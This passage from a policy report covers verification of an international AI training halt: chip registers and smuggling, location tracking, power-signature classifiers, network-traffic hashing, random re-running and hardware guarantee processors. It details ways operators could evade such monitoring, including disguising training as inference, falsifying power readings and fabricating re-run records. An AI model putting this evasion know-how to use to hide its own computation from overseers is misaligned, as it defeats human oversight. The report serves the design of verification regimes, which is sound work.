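MIRI's researchers consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Sixteen H100s use no more power than sixteen homes, so satellites are useless for finding them and investigators have to rely on people. Data centres employ technicians, electricians and cooling engineers, any of whom might tip off investigators. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of chips, and could watch repair shops, since smuggled chips also break down.

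These ratings are Scher and colleagues' estimates and aren't based on trials. A government could run a trial fairly cheaply by setting up clusters of several sizes and seeing how many its analysts found without being told where to look.

Most of these methods work best for a government searching its own territory, where it can demand records and question people. But the United States and China would each worry mainly about what the other government was hiding. American police can't run a sting operation in Shenzhen, and a government that wants to cheat can order its own investigators to overlook a site. For finding chips that another government has hidden, Scher and colleagues put more weight on satellites, electricity data, whistleblowers and knowledge of the black market. A government could also divide 10,000 chips evenly among ten military bases. Scher and colleagues are unsure a search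 would find a site with 1,000 chips, and each base could reach the training limit on its own in 12 days.

### How many chips, and how many are missing?

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. Scher and colleagues fitted a curve to data on known AI supercomputers and concluded that relatively few buildings hold most of the chips, although most clusters are small. An authority that started with the biggest sites would therefore register most of the world's chips within days. It would then spend the next two years looking for the rest.

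China is the largest complication. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former US congressman says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He is arguing against new export controls, and the figure helps his case. If it is roughly right, more than a million Chinese-designed chips a year are going into data centres. No American company has sales records for these chips, so only the Chinese authorities could supply the records.

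The US government already has some of the records that a register of American chips would need. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None of them had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments to China of the H200, the model it had permission to sell there. A register that treated licensed chips as delivered would have wrongly listed hundreds of thousands of them as being in China.

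Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably entered China illegally, a range too wide to plan a search around. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes how the nonprofit C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips along regional trade routes and linked another $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has shown that all of its hardware went to China. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says that Senator Mike Rounds's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. At about $31,000 per H100, the price in MIRI's draft, eight such deals would buy roughly 25,000 chips, and $4.6 billion would buy nearly 150,000.

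These figures count shipments, licences and suspicious purchases, so they can't be added up to a world total, but they do show how complete a register would have to be. If inspectors found 99% of a million chips, the missing 10,000 could together reach the training limit in little more than a day. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock, which is why Scher and colleagues reject registering only new chips and waiting for the old ones to become a small share of the total.

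### Location tracking since 2025

The United States has begun building parts of this system to keep advanced chips out of China. Its main legislative effort is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

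The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has diverted them. Besides devices, the bill accepts physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits need not be random, and that a company expecting one can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and any inspection under a Halt would face the same problem.

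Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether chips can report their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

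By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement it needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

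Nvidia now requires some customers to run location software. Its Fleet Intelligence program runs on the customer's servers and sends Nvidia data about the chips, and the company has developed a way to estimate location from network delays. According to Tom's Hardware, in early November 2026 only cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners had to enrol. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software from all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

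Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that this figure measures how widely customers use the software, not whether it catches anyone. Nvidia had not said when the requirement would take effect or exactly how audits would verify location. The software can prove cryptographically that a chip is genuine only for Nvidia's two newest generations. The H100 is one generation older, so many older chips would be easier to impersonate.

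A smuggler can also decline to install the software, an objection that Scher and colleagues raise against all tracking that depends on updates. They doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined government. They suggest combining the tracking with updates that owners want, such as security fixes, but even then they would use it only to supplement inspections. If almost every legitimate owner took part, the lack of a signal from a chip that Nvidia had sold would still be a good reason to send an inspector.

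The Megaspeed case shows that knowing where chips are isn't enough to establish who is using them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had counted every one of its chips at Megaspeed's sites. The US government still put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, in November 2026. A customer in another country can use a chip over the internet while it stays where its owner declared it. The Commerce Department issued a rule against some such rentals the same month. Under a Halt, the register would also have to record who operates and rents the chips.

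Most of these measures would need to be extended before they could support a Halt. The Chip Security Act deals with chips sent abroad, so it does not cover the large data centres in the United States. It is meant to inform the US government, but a Halt would also require China to have the same kind of information about American chips. China would be unlikely to accept Nvidia running an inventory of Chinese data centres for American officials.

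Export controls may make a joint register harder to build. A Chinese company that bought smuggled chips has good reason to keep them out of any inventory the United States can see, and its suppliers could go to prison. An agreement would probably have to offer such owners an amnesty, or pay them for their chips, to get them to come forward. The US Senate has passed a bill that would instead give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers. That could help find hidden chips, but it wouldn't encourage their owners to declare them.

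### Limiting new chips

The draft agreement would stop chip production wherever inspectors couldn't follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, which would leave them fewer chips to find.

Tracking new chips should be easier than finding old ones. Most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three of TSMC's plants support. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips use. That memory also helps inspectors tell AI chips from phone chips. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. It allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and to weigh or even x-ray vehicles coming out.

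Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them long after its owner has left the agreement. The United States and China would therefore both have to consent to equipment sales between members, while chip sales between members would normally go ahead.

The short life of the chips strengthens the case for stopping production altogether, because the existing stock would gradually wear out. But the moratorium that Barnett and colleagues described in July 2025 depends on acting before the hardware needed for dangerous AI exists. They cited a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If that forecast was about right, compute had grown around fivefold by the end of 2026, and the case for the moratorium has weakened as a result.

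The main objection is that existing chips may already be enough to train a dangerous system. Under the draft's assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. This is a thousand times what DeepSeek-V3 took, and data centres of that size already exist. Nobody knows whether a training run that large would produce a dangerous system. But a government worried enough to close the world's chip factories would have to monitor such sites too, so it would need a register of the largest data centres anyway. Limiting production would mainly keep the number of smaller clusters to be found later from growing.

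Chip controls could also encourage a second supply chain, which would add factories to monitor when the draft relies on there being few. The former congressman in Townhall voted in 1998 to restrict exports of American satellite technology, and says that foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts. He thinks chip controls have helped Huawei in the same way. China wanted its own chip industry well before those controls, so it is hard to say how much of Huawei's growth they caused. If China joined the agreement, its factories would be inspected and it could buy chips from other members, so it would have less reason to build a separate industry. If it stayed out, other countries could still refuse to sell it equipment, but nobody would be counting the chips it made.

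## How could inspectors check what registered chips are doing?

A register shows where AI chips are and who is responsible for them, but the same chips can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model. One of the agenda's starred questions is therefore how governments can monitor the compute they know about. Barnett and Scher want methods that reveal as little as possible about legitimate work, because companies guard their code and model weights, some governments will use AI for military work, and a detailed record of what everyone does with AI would be very useful to an authoritarian regime.

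### How much inspectors may see

Barnett and Scher ask for the simplest workable system in two settings. With *low access*, inspectors can't read the code on the chips, so they have to rely on outside evidence, such as power use, or on physical restrictions, such as slow connections between chips. Rival governments would probably start with low access. With *high access* and a moderate amount of trust, as when a government monitors domestic companies, inspectors might be able to read the code. The task is then to build a program that cloud companies could use to check that their customers' jobs follow the rules.

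The agenda builds on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Scher and MIRI research manager Lisa Thiergart. They examined how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, assuming that any cheater would be a government with plenty of money and expertise. One of their main conclusions is that access can substitute for new technology. Inspectors who can read all the code can recognise a training run with existing technology, but few governments would give a rival that access.

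Most of the methods contribute to what Scher and Thiergart call *compute accounting*. A data centre's operator shows what its chips were doing, until the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The limits in MIRI's later draft agreement make this a demanding standard. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 11,700 days, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s does three million chip-days of work in a month. To rule out such a run, its operator would have to account for 99.6% of the month's work, or 99.97% of a year's.

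The table gives Scher and Thiergart's rough estimates for four methods.

| Method | What inspectors need | Feasibility | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugging the data centre | Evidence about its power supply | High | Under 1 year |
| Limiting connections between chips | Access to the building and its network equipment | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and network readings with those of approved jobs | Sensors, and temporary access to code | High | Under 2 years |
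| Re-running part of the declared work | Code, data and weights, inside a trusted data centre | Medium | 1–5 years |

### Switching chips off or separating them

Chips without power can't train anything. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off by checking its electricity supply, using what they know about its backup generators, and perhaps looking at thermal images. These checks don't reveal anything about the owner's code or customers. But a shutdown also stops all useful work, including work on any other important computers in the building. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against housing AI chips with other computers, and consider a shutdown suitable for emergencies and periods of transition.

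Limiting the connections between chips would hinder large training runs while letting inference continue. A large training run divides the work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. Inference doesn't need this exchange, because each customer's question can be processed separately. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in "pods" of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else.

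A rough calculation shows why this could work. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per correction, the pods would have to exchange about 200 gigabytes for each update to the model. That would take more than five hours over a link carrying 10 megabytes per second, and a training run can take many thousands of updates. The same link could carry over two million tokens of text per second, though.

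Inspectors could enforce bandwidth limits with existing network equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing any code. The limits would hamper some permitted work with images and video, which need far more bandwidth than text. Researchers are also finding ways to train models over slower connections, which would make the limits less effective.

Connection limits can stop a data centre from working as one giant computer, but the draft agreement's training limit is so low that inspectors would still have to check what each pod was doing. A single pod of 128 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without exchanging data with its neighbours. A pod of 16 would need two years, but the largest models might not fit in its memory.

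Scher and colleagues include these limits in the draft as one option. Another is to restrict the chips' numerical precision, which would help separate AI from other work because scientific simulations often need higher precision than AI does.

### What power use reveals

Sensors could measure how much electricity the chips use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose comparing these measurements with what the declared jobs should have needed. Signs of hidden work would be chips that use too much power, declared jobs that take too long, or a pattern of power use that doesn't fit the declared job. The study is a working paper from the research organisation RAND, based partly on 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

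A small error in measuring total power could hide a lot of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia states an accuracy of plus or minus 5% for the built-in power readings on two old chip generations. Nvidia gives no figure for the total-energy counter on the generation before the H100. If every meter in a data centre with 100,000 H100s read 5% too low, inspectors might overlook the work of about 5,000 chips, which could reach the draft's upper limit in just over two days. Separate sensors could be more accurate, but inspectors would also need to predict the correct power use for each declared job. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

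Changes in power use over time are more informative. Each training step ends with an update to the model's weights. This update is the easiest sign of training to recognise, because the chip spends much of it waiting for its memory and draws less power.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outsider could classify a chip's work in this way. They clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open models or did one of 25 non-AI tasks. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that weren't in its training data.

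Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. Each disguise slowed training by between 28% and 69%. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the other, a light form of post-training that changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, in 48% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule designed for that disguise raised the figure to at least 98%.

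These results are better than Scher and Thiergart had reason to expect. They thought a government might disguise training just by making it about 20% slower, a slowdown it could easily tolerate. But Gargiulo and Kulp chose the disguises themselves and wrote the extra rule to fit the one that worked best. A government could keep inventing new disguises, and the classifier performed worse on unfamiliar disguises than on unfamiliar models. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one chip, with models of at most 21 billion weights. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, so inspectors might need longer recordings for bigger models.

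At 97% accuracy, one round of readings in a data centre with 100,000 chips would misclassify about 3,000 of them. Repeating the readings would reduce random mistakes, but some unusual jobs might look suspicious every time. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear evidence in steps, starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

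Inspectors could also use chips' built-in sensors, which require no new equipment. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used them to classify 93 training jobs (59 of them disguised), 40 inference jobs and 19 others. Average accuracy was 98.2% across twenty kinds of disguise, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, but the hardest kind was detected only 42.6% of the time.

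The chips' built-in readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could replace them with false ones. This matters less for domestic monitoring, because a cloud company could monitor its customers and usually controls that software itself. Rival countries would want their own probes, and would need physical access to install and guard them.

Power readings contain much less private information than code, but other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models. A government might therefore fear that a probe on every chip was there to steal its models. Inspectors could probably use probes that measure less often, because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well with 1/256 as many measurements. They did not test how much private information such a probe would still reveal.

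Scher and Thiergart also propose a method that doesn't require inspectors to recognise every possible kind of job. Inspectors would read the code for a data centre's most common permitted jobs once and record the power and network patterns those jobs produce. Afterwards they would watch only the power and network readings, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Operators would lose some privacy because inspectors would occasionally see their code, and an operator that updates its software every week would have to show it to them often.

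This kind of classification works only if training and inference remain different, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that they may converge. Some post-training already consists largely of having a model write answers, which is inference, and then rewarding the good ones. Models can also become more capable by doing more computation per answer, without further training. If that made existing models dangerous, governments would have to limit some kinds of inference too, and inspectors would need to do more than distinguish inference from training.

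### Recording network traffic

A data centre also has to communicate with the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording all this traffic without letting inspectors read it. A device on the cables would compute a *hash* of each message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message. Recovering the message from its hash is practically impossible. Inspectors would get the hashes, and the operator would keep the messages.

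Inspectors could later pick a hash at random and ask for the message behind it. The operator would send the message to a secure facility, where a computer would check that it matched the hash and that the declared job produced it. The device would also standardise the timing of messages and the technical information attached to them, so that nobody could use either to smuggle out data.

Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other, because simple optical splitters would let the operator see everything that went to the inspectors. This avoids having to prove that a complicated chip has no hidden functions, which is one of the hardest problems in verification between rivals. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They think a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

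The operator would have to store all traffic, including what millions of people had typed into chatbots, for as long as the agreement required. The scheme therefore protects the operator's secrets from inspectors better than it protects customers' privacy from the operator.

Recording traffic at the edge of a data centre is meant to stop anyone from getting the results of hidden work out, but it doesn't directly prevent the work. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants to keep rivals from using a new model, but it is less reassuring for MIRI, which wants to prevent the training itself.

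Inspectors could learn more from taps inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would log a random sample of the data passing between servers or individual chips, so that a trusted computer could compare it with the declared work. Manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips for the taps to capture everything the chips exchange. Taps further from the chips would be easier to add to existing data centres but would miss more of the traffic. If the data were encrypted, the operator would have to hand over the keys, which could weaken its security.

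### Re-running a random sample

The most informative method is to repeat some of the work and check whether the results match. Yonadav Shavit proposed this for training in 2023, and Scher and Thiergart build on his idea. A developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and records the data and settings it used. Inspectors choose one segment of the run, start from the saved weights and repeat the computation. They should end up with approximately the weights the developer saved next. For inference, they can rerun a customer's question and compare the answers.

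Inspectors don't need to repeat much. Suppose a fraction f of the segments is falsely declared. A randomly chosen segment is then honest with probability 1 − f, and n such segments are all honest with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the segments are false and inspectors check 300, they have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of catching the cheater. The total number of segments hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than 300. In a similar example from Cankaya and colleagues, if one in a thousand network records is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detecting false records.

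In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, even 1% is a lot of computing. The table shows how many checks smaller violations would require, using the draft's upper limit on training.

| Share of work falsely declared | Equivalent number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 12 days | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 117 days | 3,000 |
| 0.016% | 16 | 2 years | 19,000 |

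The checks would take little computing power. If each segment were one hour of work by one chip, the data centre would complete nearly 29 million segments in 12 days, and inspectors would repeat 300 of them. They would have to do the checks during those 12 days to stop a run before it finished.

The formula assumes that the operator has declared every segment. Inspectors can select only declared work, so further checks would reveal nothing about chips that the operator claimed were idle. Power sensors and network taps would have to detect undeclared work. Some of it can look innocent, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would need to know how much repetition was normal to assess such a difference.

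The formula also assumes that inspectors choose segments at random, that the operator can't change the records after learning which segments were chosen, and that a check always exposes a false segment. If each check had only a 50% chance of exposing one, the probability of success with 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fabricate records that pass a re-run without having done the work. They consider tests for such records an open research problem.

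Honest work can also fail to match exactly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that this can make the same model, with the same input and random seed, produce different answers on different chips. A cheater could blame every discrepancy on rounding.

Recent work has reduced this problem for inference. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compare each token of an answer with the one a trusted copy of the model would choose from the same random seed. This leaves the provider little room to deviate and requires no extra work from it. They have released a version for vLLM, a common program for running language models. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to predict the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia chip, including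 the H100, if the operator reports the hardware and software it used. Each check then either passes or fails. Since a Halt would forbid most large training runs, inference would probably make up most of the declared AI work.

### Who could be trusted with the code

These checks have to run on a computer that holds the code, data and weights. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that both governments guard. The inspecting government would supply and operate the chips so that it could trust the results. The inspected government would control the surrounding room, limit the information that left it and check people as they left.

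*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from a group led by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes a similar proposal. The parties would build and secure a neutral data centre together. An operator would first send the other side hashes of its code and data, and later reveal the originals only inside the neutral data centre. Matching hashes would prove that these were the same files. The other side could run secret tests on them, for instance to see whether a model could help with biological weapons, and only the results would leave the building.

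Some of this is possible with *confidential computing*, a feature of newer AI chips that lets several parties run an agreed program on data that none of them can see in full. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data. He thinks this approach is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it for state secrets because the feature was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a country such as the United States or China.

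Military chips are the hardest to check, since even a data centre's location can be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in containers. Inspectors could examine these and then monitor them after the owner had moved them to an undisclosed place. They also advise governments not to put AI chips next to other sensitive equipment now, because that would make later inspections harder to accept.

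### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing using what existed in July 2025, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". They are optimistic about devices placed outside the chips, which they think engineers might design, build and deploy in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart think verification is likely to be feasible even if governments need it very soon, provided political will is strong and inspectors get enough access. But they say the vast majority of methods in their report need years of development.

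These estimates differ partly because they describe different amounts of work. A few months may be enough to build one monitoring device. To watch every AI chip closely, governments might need millions of these devices, a way to show that nobody has tampered with them, and a trusted place to analyse the data. Baker and colleagues think operators will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. The power tests and the network design are progress on two of them, but in April 2026 Harack still expected a complete and robust system to take a few years.

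The proposals are also designed for different conditions. Baker and colleagues consider rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which is far above the draft agreement's upper limit on training. They say their external sensors suit agreements in which a small share of undeclared computing matters little. Harack and colleagues deliberately make harder assumptions, including that developers can train models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. Their timetable is therefore more relevant to the kind of Halt MIRI proposes, although they don't assess the draft agreement, which appeared four months later.

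The papers disagree most clearly about how much to rely on human sources. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. These three need little new technology and could start first, though their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal they were. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to work well. Harack and colleagues think such methods are too unreliable and pose too many security problems for an agreement to rely mainly on them, but would use them alongside technical checks. The disagreement matters most in the first years of a Halt, when few of the technical methods would be ready and a government that distrusted human sources would have to switch off more chips.

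The reports broadly agree on the central point, that verification is achievable with a few years of work. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, because the same people worked on several of them. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-wrote both that report and the RAND paper. Kulp worked on both the RAND paper and the power tests. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and for outside experts to try to defeat the proposed systems, which would test the estimates better than another report would.

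## Could chips be built to enforce a halt themselves?

Power probes and network recorders monitor unmodified AI chips from outside, but Barnett and Scher also ask whether the chips themselves could enforce a Halt. Their agenda includes questions about hardware-enabled mechanisms, protection against tampering, chips that can run models but can't train them, and chips that accept only approved workloads. Such controls are attractive because they would keep a forbidden training run from starting, whereas an inspector who finds one still has to get somebody to stop it.

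In July 2025, MIRI's team rated hardware-enabled mechanisms Low for readiness, a month after researchers had published a design for them. The team rated inference-only hardware Medium, and in October 2026 other researchers proposed a ten-year pause based on such hardware.

### A processor that checks the rules

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple describe a general-purpose version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports. They would add to each AI chip a *guarantee processor*, a small computer that monitors what the chip does and can block it, and a *secure enclosure*, a casing that protects the chip and the processor from tampering. The guarantees are flexible because governments could change the rules after the chips were in use, which they would have to do if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

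The scheme relies on digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. With a rule against training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, it might work like this:

1. The governments write the rule as a program and each signs it with its own secret key.
2. The guarantee processor, which has held the public keys since it left the factory, checks the signatures. It refuses a rule that lacks one, and also refuses an older rule, so that the owner can't go back to a laxer version.
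3. The chip's owner submits a job and declares what it is.
4. The processor compares the declaration with the rule. It also watches the data going into and out of the chip, since the owner could lie.
5. If the job complies, the processor lets it run. Otherwise it stops the chip or cuts its connections.

The fourth step is the hardest. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips takes only 10²⁰ operations on each, so no single chip comes close to MIRI's proposed limit. The chips would have to exchange signed records of their operations and add them up. A simpler rule would forbid fast connections among more than a certain number of chips, but a small cluster can still exceed the limit if it runs for long enough.

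Governments could also limit the processor to reporting. It would sign a statement that a job had stayed within the limit, without revealing the job's code, and people would handle enforcement. This would probably appeal more to a government that didn't want foreign officials deciding what its computers could do.

At the other extreme, a chip's permission to run could expire. If every chip needed a new signed licence each month, governments could impose a halt by not issuing any. This would have the problems that Barnett and Scher worry about in any off switch. Whoever held the signing keys could shut down a rival's economy, and a thief who copied them could lift the restrictions. Requiring several signatures makes theft and abuse harder, but it also lets any signatory block renewal.

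### Trusting a chip that a rival may have built

Banks already keep their most important secret keys in sealed devices that erase the keys if someone opens the case. An AI chip is harder to seal because it uses hundreds of watts, needs constant cooling and exchanges huge amounts of data with other chips. Attackers might also work for a government, with good laboratories and plenty of spare chips to practise on.

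The enclosure doesn't have to withstand such people forever if opening it leaves visible damage. Inspectors then only have to visit often enough to notice the damage before a forbidden training run could finish. An attack that requires cutting into each enclosure is also slow to repeat on thousands of chips. A software flaw would be much worse, since someone who found it could use it on every chip at once.

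The manufacturer could also cheat. American companies design most AI chips, so China would suspect that the guarantee processor contained a hidden way to ignore the rules, or to switch off Chinese data centres in a crisis. The United States would have similar fears about processors on Huawei's chips.

Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that each government can look for flaws. To check that the factory followed the design, each side could pick chips at random, cut them open and compare their circuits with it. If 1% of chips contained a secret change, destroying 300 chips this way would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been altered, provided that the laboratory could recognise the change. Such inspection is more plausible for a processor that only checks rules, because it can be much simpler than an AI chip.

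Another option is to give each chip two guarantee processors, one American and one Chinese, and to run a job only if both authorize it. A hidden flaw in the American processor wouldn't help the United States cheat, because the Chinese one would still block the job. But either country could hide a command in its processor that stopped the other's chips. A government might well decide that reducing the risk of cheating doesn't justify a greater risk of sabotage to computers its economy depends on.

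For reasons like these, Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors at first in MIRI's draft agreement.

### What training needs that inference does not

Chips that can't train models at all would need fewer rules. To see what such a chip would have to lack, take one layer of a model, which multiplies an input x by a table of weights W:

y = Wx.

In inference, this multiplication is nearly all the layer does. In training, the computer also works out how the model's final error depends on y. Call the result g. The computer multiplies g by the weights again, as Wᵀg, to pass the error back to the previous layer. It multiplies g by the original input, as gxᵀ, to find out how each weight should change. Then it adjusts the weights:

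W ← W − η gxᵀ,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the correction. Each of the three multiplications takes about two operations per weight for every token. That is why training takes about 6 × N × D operations, while inference takes 2 × N per token.

Training also needs memory to hold each x until the error comes back. It needs fast connections too, because every chip must share its results before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains.

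All three multiplications are the same kind of arithmetic, so a general-purpose chip that can do the first can do the other two. Chip designers therefore have to restrict something else, such as the order in which the chip performs its operations, the amount of arithmetic it can do, or the weights it will accept.

Cutting a chip's arithmetic capacity would do surprisingly little to slow text generation. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, point out that generating text needs a lot of memory and not much calculation. A mainstream AI chip uses less than 10% of its arithmetic capacity while generating text. A chip with more memory and far less arithmetic capacity could therefore be better at generating text and worse at training. Reading a long prompt does take a lot of arithmetic, but data centres can give that job to different chips.

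Restricting a chip to approved weights is stricter. A chip that could only compute y = Wx could still be used to train a model through inference alone, though very inefficiently, by making small random changes to the weights, running the model, and keeping the changes that help. Restricting the weights would prevent this because the chip would not run the altered ones.

### A ten-year pause built on inference chips

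In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". It would stop the training of frontier models for about ten years by changing which chips the world makes. Berkeley statistician William Fithian and Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. They also defended it with the economist Barry Eichengreen in the Mint op-ed *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

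The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing too. They would stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but be useless in practice for training new ones. Holliday says governments could configure these chips to run only approved models that had passed safety standards. Owners of existing chips would register them, accept checks that they weren't being used for training, and phase them out as the new ones arrived.

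One version of the new chip would have the weights of an approved model built permanently into its circuits. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that chips designed for a single model already exist, but that few companies want them because a better model soon makes them obsolete. A pause would remove that drawback, but if an approved model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, nobody could retrain it on those chips, and owners might have to scrap them.

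Researchers could still do some training in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where they would use the older kind of chip for declared and transparent work.

Enforcement would depend on the chip supply chain. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML relies on a single German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from few sources. Fithian argues that China has come closest to making everything at home but is still far from succeeding. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. He would trace old chips through financial records, since a company that buys $10 million worth of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities to get the deduction.

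*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also favours stopping the production of AI chips, and calls this simple because inspectors would need to watch only a few key suppliers. The chip moratorium that MIRI's team assessed in 2025 was similar. The October proposal differs by offering a replacement, so countries could keep expanding their use of AI and chipmakers would still have something to sell.

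That replacement is also central to the economic argument. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday expect countries to keep the economic benefits of inference while avoiding the disruption that further training might cause. Similarly, an analyst quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) saw no "material slowdown" in growth from a pause in general, because companies could keep serving customers with current models. But after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other executives called for slower development in September, Nvidia's shares fell 3% in a day, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%. These are small losses for companies whose main product might become illegal, so investors presumably thought a ban was unlikely. Neither the analyst nor the investors were judging a ten-year ban on training chips, which would hurt Nvidia far more than the companies that rent its chips out.

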